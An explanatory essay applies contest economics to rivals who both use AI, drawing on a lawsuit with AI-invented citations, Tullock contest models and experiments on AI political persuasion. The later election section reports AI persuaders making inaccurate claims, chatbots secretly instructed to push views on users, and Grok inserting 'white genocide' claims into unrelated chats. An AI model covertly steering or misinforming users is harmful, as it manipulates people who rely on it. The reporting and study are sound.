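# When both sides of a contest adopt AI: which advantages cancel out and which do not

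## Contests, and what it means for both sides to adopt AI

People use artificial intelligence (AI) in many settings where one side's success is the other side's failure. Campaigns use it to win votes, litigants to win lawsuits, applicants to win jobs, traders to beat other traders to a profit, and spammers to get past mail filters. In each case, the value of AI depends on what the rival has. A lawyer who can draft a brief in an hour has an edge over an opponent who needs a week, but perhaps none over an opponent who also needs an hour. Some of the dangers people fear from AI may therefore fade as it spreads, because the people under threat will have it too, while others may persist or grow. Telling them apart requires clear definitions of a contest and of what it means for both sides to have AI.

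A lawsuit from Aberdeen, Mississippi, has most of the features of a contest in which both sides adopt AI. Tom Withers, a lawyer licensed in Louisiana, sued the city over legal fees. In November 2025 the city asked the federal court to rule without a trial, and Withers's side filed a brief in opposition. The city's lead lawyer had used an AI tool for legal research, and Withers's lead lawyer had used another to draft the brief. Neither checked the output. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find six of the precedents cited in the filings, four from the city and two from Withers, because they did not exist.

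The *Sanctions Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, from June 2026, describes what followed. All four lawyers had to explain themselves at a hearing in January, after which the judge halted the case and cancelled the March trial. In June the judge fined the lawyers, removed them from the case and gave the clients sixty days to find new ones. The court could not decide the city's request for a ruling on the basis of such papers. 404 Media reported in *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial* that Rob Freund, a lawyer who often writes about such errors, suggested that two clients had in effect paid a chatbot to argue against itself.

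The case is extreme. The lawyers broke the duty to read what they cite, which is much older than AI. But even without the invented precedents, both sides can write more with less effort, neither has an obvious advantage over the other, and the judge has more to read.

### Contest, decider, adoption

In economics, a contest is a rivalry in which each side's chance of winning a prize rises with its own effort and falls with its opponents' effort (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, *Contest Functions*, 2012). Effort can be money, hours, lawyers, advertisements or soldiers. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* counts elections, litigation, war, lobbying, sport and patent races as contests. It distinguishes them from ordinary trade, in which people exchange things they already own rather than fight over who will own them. Because each side's chances depend on its effort relative to the other's,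 a litigant with a better brief gains little if the opponent's brief has improved just as much, whereas a baker who buys a better oven can bake more bread whatever the baker across the street does.

The decider is the person or mechanism that settles the contest, such as voters, a judge, an employer, a market price, or a mail filter. Jia and colleagues describe one family of models in which the decider is an audience, such as a judge, who draws conclusions from the evidence that both contestants produce. Such an audience has limited time, makes mistakes, and has to get through whatever the rivals send.

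Adoption is symmetric when both sides use AI and gain equally from it. It is one-sided when only one side uses AI, or when both use it but only one gains. Very commonly, adoption falls between the two, and both sides gain but by different amounts.

In court, AI may be adopted by both sides or by only one. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), a study of civil cases in US federal courts, describes one possible future in which private litigants answer each other's AI-assisted filings with more filings, and another in which plaintiffs with AI sue government agencies that cannot easily expand their capacity to respond. Employers' lawyers already complain of a problem similar to the agencies'. In Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (a pro se litigant is one without a lawyer), they say that workers use AI to file in bulk,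 which prolongs cases and makes settlements more expensive. These lawyers have a stake in the issue, and their clients had professional help before workers had AI, so adoption by one side can reduce an existing advantage as well as create a new one.

### Equal access, equal skill, equal gain

"Both sides have AI" can mean that both can get the tools, that both know how to use them, or that both benefit from them equally. Adoption is symmetric only when both sides benefit equally, which neither equal access nor equal skill guarantees.

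*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) studies unequal access to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with considerable autonomy. People can differ in whether they have an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. A product on open sale is of little use to someone who cannot afford it or whose language it handles badly. A user with many agents can try many routes at once. A large law firm and a lone plaintiff may subscribe to the same model and still have unequal access in ways that affect their case.

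Skill is the ability to turn the output into something useful. Sharp and colleagues point to knowledge of the subject, supervision of the agents and how well the agents fit into existing work, and they conclude that nominally equal access can still bring very different benefits. Two sides can also be equally skilled without being highly skilled, as with the lawyers in Aberdeen, who were about equally careless.

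Even if both sides have the same tools and use them equally well, one side may gain more because AI helps more with its task than with its rival's. Writing a plausible accusation, for instance, may be easier to automate than refuting one. Contest theory can represent this difference with some of the formulas that Jia and colleagues review, in which one contestant gets better odds than the other from the same effort.

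In a small experiment, people who all had AI agents gained unequally because some of the agents used a better model. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market among 69 of the AI developer's employees, whose agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each participant's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent, in a market where the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once the researchers allowed for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions.

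Trades of snowboards and ping-pong balls among volunteers at one company are weak evidence about real markets. The more troubling finding is that participants rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair. People who do not know they are losing have no reason to look for a better tool, so they may never start to catch up and even out the contest.

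*Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite* (2026) also considers unequal versions of the same technology, using a game-theoretic model. It assumes that rivals cannot fully keep AI from each other, so each tries to hold the more capable version. "Dynamite" is an extra move that beats ordinary ones. In a seven-move variant, both players have it, but the weaker player's Dynamite defeats only two of the opponent's moves. The weaker player changes strategy to limit the damage, but the stronger player still wins more often than it loses. Advocates of AI agents that trade on people's behalf have suggested remedies for this problem, which assume that people have to arrange symmetry. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reviews two: a baseline service for everybody, and credentials that let an agent deal only with agents of similar ability.

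### Four results, often several at once

The hopeful result is neutralization, in which each side's chance of winning returns to what it was before either had AI. Neutralization refers only to the odds. If two litigants' chances were sixty to forty before AI and are sixty to forty again after both adopt it, their AI tools have neutralized each other, even if both litigants now spend twice as much.

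If each side raises its effort in reply to the other, and neither improves its chance of winning, the result is an arms race. Economists have long counted such effort as waste. *An Introduction to Contests* recounts Gordon Tullock's 1967 argument that firms competing for a monopoly spend most of the profit it would bring, and that this spending is a loss to society. An arms race can stop escalating. In the model of cyberattack and defence in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the two sides can settle into a steady state, though it may be an expensive one. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any "rapid, adversarial iteration to apply a common technology to opposing purposes". That definition covers two rivals before the same judge, and also a magazine and the people who flood it with stories, where the magazine is both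 a party to the contest and the judge.

Lock-in is an early lead that persists after the rival has adopted the same tools. *The Adversarial Discount* proves that, under certain conditions, both sides end up in the same place no matter which one invests more at the start, so there is no lock-in. Sharp and colleagues describe how an early lead could persist. A dominant firm's private data improve its agents, better agents attract more users, and those users generate more data, which smaller rivals cannot match.

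Collateral damage is harm to the decider, to bystanders or to the purpose of the contest, beyond the gains and losses of the rivals. Judge Aycock's lost hours are an example. Such damage can occur without an arms race, and even when only one side uses AI. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* describes a Minnesota man whose handwritten complaint a federal court had dismissed. He came back with a complaint written with ChatGPT and Claude, plus 50 additional filings. The court had to read and catalogue all of them before the judge dismissed the case again.

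Some of these results can occur together. An arms race can accompany either neutralization or lock-in, and collateral damage can accompany any of them. Only neutralization and lock-in exclude each other, since a lead that persists has not cancelled out. The odds may therefore return to normal while spending keeps rising. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), a model of financial trading in which "alpha" is a trader's return above the market's, calls this combination a "Red Queen equilibrium". In this equilibrium, a firm that is undecided about AI would earn no extra return from it after costs. Spending per firm still rises, because any firm that stops upgrading falls behind the others, and total adoption exceeds the level that would be best for society.

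### Five contests

Five rivalries in which AI is already at work differ in who settles them and in what the public needs from them.

| Contest | Who competes | Prize | Decider | What society wants from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Parties and candidates | Office | Voters | A government that informed voters actually chose |
| Lawsuit | Plaintiff and defendant | The money or right in dispute | Judge or jury | A fair verdict at a bearable cost |
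| Hiring | Applicants | The job | Employer | A good match between person and job |
| Trading | Investors and trading firms | Profit from being right before others | Market price | An accurate price |
| Spam filtering and software security | Spammers against mail providers; attackers against defenders | A reader's attention; entry to a system | The mail filter; the system's defences | Mail and software that people can rely on |

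Contests differ more in who or what decides them than in who competes. Voters, judges and employers are people with limited attention, and they may adopt AI themselves, which changes the contest again. In the stock market, everyone's trades together set the price of a share, so there is no single decider. In the contest over spam, one side competes by using a mail filter, which also decides which messages get through.

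The last column matters because a contest can serve its purpose less well even when neither side gains an advantage. A court that settled every case by tossing a coin would treat plaintiff and defendant alike, but its verdicts would have nothing to do with the merits. Something milder could happen in a real court if both sides tripled the length of their briefs and the judge began to skim. Each side's chances, averaged over many cases, might not change, but the verdicts would follow the merits less closely. A contest can also serve its purpose better while the rivals waste money. In *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, some use of AI makes prices more accurate on average, even though the firms overspend on it.

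Two essays from February 2026 focus on this concern. Schneier and Sanders write about institutions, such as newspapers, academic journals, courts and employers, that relied on the difficulty of writing to limit the number of submissions. They welcome the help AI gives people who could never afford a ghostwriter, but they worry that fraud and the volume of submissions will undermine these institutions, whoever wins the individual contests.

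Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, separate the outputs of legal work, such as contracts and motions, from the outcomes clients pay for, such as a dispute resolved in their favour. They argue that cheaper outputs need not make outcomes cheaper when the other side's outputs get cheaper too. They note that estate planning usually has no opponent, so it avoids the arms race that may use up the savings in a lawsuit.

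## When equal gains cancel out: the mathematics of contests

The argument that cheaper briefs need not make lawsuits cheaper has an exact counterpart in a formula that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980. After Tullock's 1967 argument about monopolies, many economists assumed that competition for a prize always uses up its whole value. Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (reprinted in 2008) disputed that assumption. Charles Rowley, who edited Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005), describes the game behind the dispute as a lottery. Players buy as many tickets as they like, one ticket is drawn from a hat, and its holder wins a prize of known value.

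### The Tullock contest

Call the two sides' efforts x₁ and x₂, where effort means the output of whatever the contest runs on, such as pages of argument or advertisements. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total, like a share of the tickets in the hat:

p₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)

A unit of effort costs side 1 an amount c₁ and side 2 an amount c₂. AI enters the model as a fall in these costs. If the prize is worth V to both sides, side 1 expects a profit of

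V · x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − c₁ · x₁

Every extra page helps a little less than the one before. Side 1 therefore keeps writing until the next page would add only as much as it costs, and side 2 does the same. In calculus, this means

V · x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c₁  and  V · x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c₂

Dividing one equation by the other gives x₂/x₁ = c₁/c₂, so a side whose pages cost half as much writes twice as many. Putting that back into either equation gives side 1's effort (swap the subscripts for side 2):

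x₁ = V · c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)²

At these efforts, neither side can do better by changing its own effort alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Side 1's chance of winning is c₂/(c₁ + c₂), and its expected profit is V times the square of that chance. The results below assume a prize of 100 and AI that halves the cost of a page.

| Who has AI | Cost per page | Pages written | Money spent | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
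|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 1 and 1 | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 | 50% and 50% | 25 and 25 |
| Side 1 only | 0.5 and 1 | 44.4 and 22.2 | 22.2 and 22.2 | 67% and 33% | 44.4 and 11.1 |
| Both sides | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50 and 50 | 25 and 25 | 50% and 50% | 25 and 25 |

When only side 1 has AI, side 2 writes slightly less than before, because against 44 pages its twenty-fifth page is no longer worth what it costs. The two sides together spend 44, compared with 50 when neither has AI. When side 2 gets AI as well, the odds, spending and profits all return to their original levels. The only lasting change is that the decider receives 100 pages instead of 50. This is neutralization combined with an arms race in pages but not in money.

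The result holds even when the sides start out unequal. A litigant with a cost of 2 per page against an opponent's 3 wins 60% of the time, and still does when both costs halve to 1 and 1.5, so any unfairness in the original odds remains.

The size of the saving doesn't change this either. If AI cut both costs to a hundredth, each side would still spend 25, and would write 2,500 pages. This is not a realistic forecast, since no judge would read a combined 5,000 pages, but it shows that in this model only the price of a page limits how much each side writes. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a surge in research funding proposals linked to AI, and notes that AI may bring the cost of effort close to zero, but leaves the design of contests under those conditions to later research.

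The extra output from a contest can benefit people outside it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models competing firms in which each firm's share of the market's revenue equals its share of total output, which is Tullock's formula with sales as the prize. Each firm expects to gain market share by automating more than its rivals, but they all automate, so their shares don't change. Consumers still gain because the firms produce more goods that people want and prices fall, whereas a judge gets no such benefit from a second fifty pages.

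### Why both sides buy the tool

The table shows why rivals would not agree to do without AI, even though each returns to a profit of 25 when both adopt it. If side 2 has no AI, adopting it raises side 1's profit by 19.4, from 25 to 44.4. If side 2 already has AI, adopting it raises side 1's profit by 13.9, from 11.1 to 25. So if the tool costs less than 13.9, each side is better off buying it whatever its rival does. At a price of 10, both sides buy it and end up with 15 each, when they would have had 25 each if neither had bought it.

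This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's sensible choice leaves both worse off. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), a model of the market for junior academic researchers, has the same structure. Each applicant adopts AI because it is individually rational, but competition cancels the gains, and everyone has to do more to keep the same relative standing.

If the tool's price is between 13.9 and 19.4, it is worth buying for a side whose rival lacks it, but not for a side whose rival already has it. Once one side buys it, the other rationally declines, so adoption stays one-sided even though both can buy the tool at the same price. A general-purpose chatbot costs very little compared with the stakes in most lawsuits, so this case probably matters more for expensive specialized systems and small prizes.

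### Decisiveness and the share of the prize consumed

In the lottery, a side with twice as many tickets wins two times out of three. Some deciders respond more sharply to a lead than that, and others hardly notice it. Tullock's general formula captures the difference by raising each effort to a power r, which measures decisiveness:

p₁ = x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ)

When the exponent r is 2, a side that puts in twice as much effort as its rival wins four times out of five. As r approaches zero, the contest becomes a coin toss. As r grows without limit, the side with more effort always wins, as in an auction where the losers also pay their bids. Jia and colleagues interpret r as a measure of noise, with low values for contests that depend heavily on luck.

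For two sides with equal costs, the same calculation gives spending of rV/4 each. The cost of a page does not appear in that expression, so equal savings from AI still cancel out. But the share of the prize that competitors spend on winning it, which economists call "rent dissipation", rises with r. With V = 100 and r = 1, each side spends 25, so together they spend half the prize. At r = 2, each spends 50, so together they spend the whole prize and their expected profit is zero.

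A more discerning decider can therefore lead everyone in a contest to put in more effort. An employer whose software ranks applications on a finer scale may raise r, and a tired judge who skims may lower it. AI could cause either change, regardless of which side has the better tool.

Above r = 2 the formula no longer works. At r = 3 it has each side spend 75 on a prize of 100, although either would do better by spending nothing. Tullock and others took such results as a sign that rivals might really spend more together than the prize was worth. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) showed in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* that, on average, rivals would not do so if they are rational and correctly predict each other's behaviour. Each varies its effort at random, so that the other cannot plan to outbid it by a little. If they can divide their spending finely enough,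 their average joint spending equals the prize.

Baye and colleagues checked this against a laboratory experiment by the economists Millner and Pratt, in which people competed for an eight-dollar prize. At r = 1 the subjects spent 56% of the prize, compared with a prediction of 50%. At r = 3 they spent 84%, far below the 150% that the misapplied formula predicted. The theory does reasonably well here, though the setting is artificial and the exponent was known in advance. Outside the laboratory, Tullock had the opposite problem of explaining why the lobbying industry is so small. According to Rowley, the proposed explanations were that lobbyists have to hide favours in inefficient forms that leave them little profit, that lobbying gets less efficient as it grows, and that some people think lobbying is wrong.

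The number of rivals matters as much as r. The formula for n identical contestants in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) implies that together they spend a share r(n − 1)/n of the prize's value, up to the full value. At r = 1, two rivals spend half of it and ten spend 90%. Two rivals spend the full value when r reaches 2, and ten do so when r reaches about 1.11. Job applicants, who usually compete with many others, are closer to spending the full value than litigants, who usually have one opponent.

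Jia and colleagues describe one form the extra effort can take, which fits the way people use text generators rather well. Each firm in a research tournament pays for a number of independent trials and submits its best result. If all the trials are equally good on average, a firm that ran 20 of the 30 has a two-in-three chance of having the best one, which is exactly Tullock's lottery with r = 1. The decider sees one entry from each side however many drafts were produced, and more drafts make the best entry better, so doubling the effort adds no burden for the decider and may even help.

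In *Search Contests* (2026), contestants look at each draft before deciding whether to pay for another. If they can continue without limit, competition uses up the entire prize. If the rules limit the number of drafts, contestants keep some profit, because sometimes every rival runs out of drafts before producing one good enough to stop at. In this model, a limit protects profits especially well when drafts are cheap, because contestants then use nearly all their drafts, pay little for them, and keep most of the prize.

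### Ratios and differences

Equal savings cancelled out in all of this because Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio of the two efforts. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that one could just as well make the chance of winning depend on the difference between them. Hirshleifer proposed a logistic curve:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x₂ − x₁)))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and k plays a role like that of r. The argument for this logistic form came partly from war. In the ratio form, a side that spends nothing loses everything if its opponent spends anything at all, whereas a country that surrenders often keeps something. Soldiers also believe that the biggest gain comes from moving from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more. The logistic curve is steepest where the two sides are equal, and the ratio curve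 is not.

The ratio and difference forms lead to different conclusions about AI. Suppose one side's effort is 2 and the other's is 1, with r = 1 in the ratio form and k = 1 in the difference form.

| Effect of AI | Efforts | Leader's chance, ratio form | Leader's chance, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 1 | 67% | 73% |
| Doubles both efforts | 4 and 2 | 67% | 88% |
| Adds 2 to both efforts | 4 and 3 | 57% | 73% |

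If AI multiplies both sides' capabilities by the same factor, the odds stay the same in the ratio form and shift toward the leader in the difference form. If AI instead gives each side the same fixed amount of help, such as one competent draft, the odds stay the same in the difference form and shift toward the weaker side in the ratio form. "Both sides gain equally" is ambiguous unless it specifies equal factors or equal amounts, and whether the gain is neutral depends on how the contest is decided.

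This was known in a more abstract form before anyone applied it to AI. In *Contest success functions*, Skaperdas (1996) derived both formulas from axioms, general properties one might want a contest to have. Both formulas require that a third party's effort not affect the contest between two others. The ratio form also requires that multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leave their chances unchanged, while the logistic form requires that adding the same amount to everyone's effort leave them unchanged. Choosing the ratio form therefore means assuming that equal proportional gains cancel out, and the result of the worked example with 25 and 50 pages follows from that assumption.

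Equal gains cancel out when multiplying both sides' efforts by the same factor leaves their chances of winning unchanged, and a formula need not be written as a ratio to have this property. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, constructed a family of formulas that can have it even though the chance of winning depends on a difference between "effective" efforts.

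The table above holds the sides' efforts fixed, but real rivals respond to each other. In Hirshleifer's example of what may happen when they do, the prize is 100, a unit of effort costs 1, and k = 0.04. If neither side spends anything, each has an even chance of winning. A first unit of effort would raise a side's chance by about one percentage point, which is worth 1 and costs 1, so neither side gains by spending, and each has an expected profit of 50. This peaceful outcome is impossible in the ratio form, because the smallest effort against an idle opponent raises the chance of winning from 50% to 100%.

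If AI cuts side 1's cost to a quarter, its best choice is an effort of 65.8, which costs it 16.5 and wins 93% of the time. Side 2 would have to fight back at full price, so it gives up and settles for a 7% chance of winning. (Hirshleifer worked this out for a prize worth four times as much to one side as to the other, which has the same effect in the model as cutting that side's cost to a quarter.) When side 2 gets the same AI, giving up no longer makes sense. Each side's best reply is to exceed the other's effort by 65.8, until that becomes so expensive that it would do better to drop out. Whatever efforts they choose, at least one side would want to change its own, and in Hirshleifer's analysis both choose their efforts at random, as in Tullock's contest above r = 2.

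The two sides are now alike again, and neither can expect to win more than half of the time. Before AI, neither thought a fight was worth having, so they spent nothing. AI made fighting less expensive, so both now spend something and are worse off than before.

Spending can rise even where it was already positive. In the model in *Success functions in large contests* (2024), many people compete for a limited number of awards, luck adds to or subtracts from each person's effort, and each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The model's formula implies that halving the cost of effort for everybody doubles both the effort and the money spent on it. So the claim that AI leaves spending unchanged is less robust than the claim that it leaves the odds unchanged. Spending also doesn't always move in one direction. With the success function in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*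 (2026), effort rises with one of the function's parameters to a sharp peak, then falls once the players begin to randomize.

### Unequal gains

In the ratio form with r = 1, if AI halves side 1's costs but cuts side 2's by only a quarter, side 1 wins 60% of the time and expects a profit of 36. Side 2 expects 16, less than the 25 it made before AI, even though its own work has become cheaper. Side 2 should still adopt the tool, because without it side 2 would make only 11.1. But if the subscription costs side 2 more than 4.9, it is better off without the tool, and the gap between the two sides widens further.

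Like the people with the weaker agents in Anthropic's market, side 2 may not notice that it is losing, because the tool does save it time. Most productivity studies measure what each user gains from AI compared with working without it, so they cannot show who loses when a rival gains more.

*Performance Manipulation* (2026) gives one reason to expect that the same AI tools will help some contestants more than others. In its model, contestants divide their effort between creative work, which depends on private expertise, and mechanistic work, which does not. AI makes mechanistic work more productive for everyone, so two contestants who rely on mechanistic work to different degrees would get different amounts of help.

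When rivals have different tasks, the formulas in Jia and colleagues' survey multiply each side's effort by its own weight. Economists have applied these formulas to litigation, assuming that the same effort is more persuasive when it comes from the side arguing for the truth. If the truthful side has a weight of 2, the other side has a weight of 1, and their costs are equal, the truthful side wins two cases in three. An equal fall in costs does not change that share. But if AI also helps a bad case look as good as a sound one, the weights converge and the truthful side's chance of winning falls towards a half, even if both litigants have the same software and use it equally well. Attackers and defenders in computer security also have different tasks, so it is natural to model AI's effect on them as a change in the weights.

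### What neutralization needs

Equal gains cancel out for identical rivals who get identical tools, because the rivals remain identical and neither formula gives one of them an edge. For unequal rivals, the odds return to their old value if both sides' costs fall by the same proportion, the tool is cheap enough for both to buy, and the decider responds only to relative effort and judges as before. If costs of 2 and 3 give the stronger side a 60% chance of winning when decisiveness, r, is 1, they give it a higher chance at any higher r, so a change in decisiveness moves the odds even when the rivals' gains are equal.

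Equal gains cancel out only if the number of contestants also stays the same, a condition that is easy to miss in two-sided examples. In Tullock's contest with r = 1, each of n identical contestants expects a profit of V/n² before entry costs. If learning the rules and filling in the forms costs 4, a prize of 100 attracts five contestants. If AI lowers that cost to 1, the prize attracts ten, and each contestant's chance of winning falls from 20% to 10%. No contestant has gained an edge over another, but the original five have each lost half their chance to people who previously found it too much trouble to enter. This seems a more realistic worry for jobs and research grants than for lawsuits between two named parties.

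### Which form does a real contest have?

In most cases nobody knows which formula describes a contest. The usual way to find out is to collect data on many contests, measure the effort on both sides, and see which curve best fits the results, but this works badly. Jia and colleagues point out that researchers can rarely observe effort, so they substitute something like money, troop numbers or casualties. Effort also responds to how the contest is going. One member of that group, estimating contest formulas from professional basketball games, had to exclude every game in which a team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players. April games also had to be excluded, because by then some teams know their final position and have stopped trying.

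Even with good data, the formulas are hard to tell apart. Jia and colleagues review attempts to choose between the logistic curve and a similar curve based on the normal distribution. One study found the normal version considerably better, while another found the logistic version better on all six of its data sets. A third compared them on a season of baseball and found very little difference. Jia and colleagues conclude that the leading models are "practically indistinguishable with data", even though their theoretical consequences are quite different. They recommend Bayesian methods, which weigh how probable the data are under each formula, and say that empirical work lags well behind the theory.

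Replacing effort with its logarithm turns the logistic form into the ratio form. Which form a contest has therefore depends partly on the units used to measure effort, and it is not obvious whether a judge's sense of a brief's strength grows with the number of pages or with the logarithm of that number. The economist Sung-Ha Hwang built a formula that includes both forms as limiting cases, to estimate which fits data from battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War better. Hwang notes that there is no consensus on the question, and battles would be a doubtful guide to how judges decide.

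It is more promising to ask what effort does in a particular contest. Skaperdas et al. (2016) report that both the ratio form and the difference form can arise from an audience that weighs evidence from two sides. In the version that Jia and colleagues set out, the ratio form arises when more effort reliably produces stronger evidence and the judge compares the two sides' evidence by the ratio of its strength. A difference form arises when effort only raises the chance of finding a particular piece of evidence of fixed value. AI that polishes arguments looks more like the ratio case, and AI that searches a million documents for one damaging email looks more like the difference case, though a single lawsuit may contain both.

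Knowing how deciders react when both sides double their effort would be enough to judge AI's effect on a contest, without knowing the whole curve. An experimenter could show some judges, voters or recruiters the material from two unequal sides, show others twice as much from each, and compare the leader's share of the decisions. If the share stayed the same, proportional gains would cancel out in that contest, at least over the range tested. If it rose, as from 73% to 88% in the example, equal tools would favour whoever was already ahead.

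## Elections: does AI persuasion on both sides cancel out?

A campaign wins votes partly by changing minds and partly by getting its own supporters to act. AI can now help with both, and many people worry that the side with AI will have an unfair advantage. A common reply is that the other side will have AI too, so the two efforts will cancel out. Spelled out, the reply has four premises:

1. Both campaigns have equally persuasive AI.
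2. The same voters hear from both campaigns.
3. Opposite effects subtract, so a voter whom one campaign moves ten points in one direction and the other campaign moves ten points back ends up where they started.
4. Nothing else changes.

If all four hold, AI persuasion on both sides cancels out. Experiments from 2026 suggest that rival campaigns could fairly easily get similarly persuasive AI. They give much less reason to think that the same voters will hear both sides, or that one side's effect will simply subtract from the other's when they do.

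### Equally persuasive AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, without being told which. After the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, they rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

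The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people recruited online to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI did better than the debaters even though they chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
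| People recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After eight hours with the tool, these debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

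The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. This is unsurprising for the AI, which the researchers had told to persuade with information, but the number of claims also predicted which humans were persuasive. Conversations in which people relied on stories or shared values worked no better than those built on facts. The experiment handicapped the humans by not letting them paste in text, whereas a real campaign worker can keep prepared answers ready.

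If both campaigns have AI with this advantage, the odds may not return to what they were before. Without AI, a campaign with elite debaters would have had an edge of 3.6 points per conversation over a campaign with untrained volunteers. If AI does the talking for both, that edge disappears, which helps the campaign with the volunteers. Speed is also much easier to buy than skill, because any campaign that can pay for a good commercial model gets it.

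Once both sides have AI, further increases in volume should cancel out, at least for as long as people keep reading. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, and the researchers' fitted line relates persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, which gives roughly two and a half points for each doubling. A campaign that makes twice as many claims as its rival would therefore lead by about two and a half points, whether the numbers are 20 and 10 or 80 and 40. The voter would have 30 claims to read in the first case and 120 in the second.

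Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false. Accuracy also varied widely between AI models. In experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found that AI models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates than for their opponents. If falsehoods persuade as well as facts do, this difference may not change who wins. But false claims from both sides still leave voters misinformed, and this harm may get worse if developers train models to compete for votes.

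Equal access also leaves both campaigns dependent on the companies that supply the models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could favor one side by choosing which positions its models will argue for. Two campaigns with identical subscriptions would then have unequal AI, and the disadvantaged campaign could not fix this by spending more on the same product.

### Reaching the same voters

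The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics for pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

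One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against each participant's view of basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

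Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people by only 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in an imaginary referendum. The open conversation shifted that vote by 21 percentage points, and the covert campaign shifted it by one point, a result too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

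The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people in the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to the app's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. Even so, the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the group.

Exposure does not explain the whole difference, however. Even if the entire covert effect came from the 60% who had at least one such conversation, the effect on them would be only about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks are probably less persuasive than an argument that someone has agreed to have. In a separate test on the same service, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to be positive about it. This shifted their views by 0.168 standard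 deviations, about half as much as the open conversation on basic income.

The experiment is a better model of a chatbot company trying to influence its users than of a campaign trying to reach voters. Velez and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. No opposing campaign can answer inside such a conversation, and someone who uses only one chatbot may never hear a reply. The cancellation argument therefore does not apply, although the small effect in the experiment is reassuring.

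The experiment also shows how the same AI can help two sides unequally. The covert chatbot moved opponents of basic income towards it by 0.057 standard deviations, but moved supporters away from it by only 0.022. The researchers found that arguments in favour were easier to work into a conversation, and that the chatbot often acknowledged the policy's benefits before criticizing it. In the open conversations, the chatbot was more persuasive against the policy, moving supporters by 0.42 and opponents by 0.22. Velez and colleagues made these comparisons after seeing the data, so the exact sizes may not hold up. Still, there is reason to doubt that two campaigns with the same software will be equally persuasive on a given issue, and which side has the advantage may depend on how the AI reaches people.

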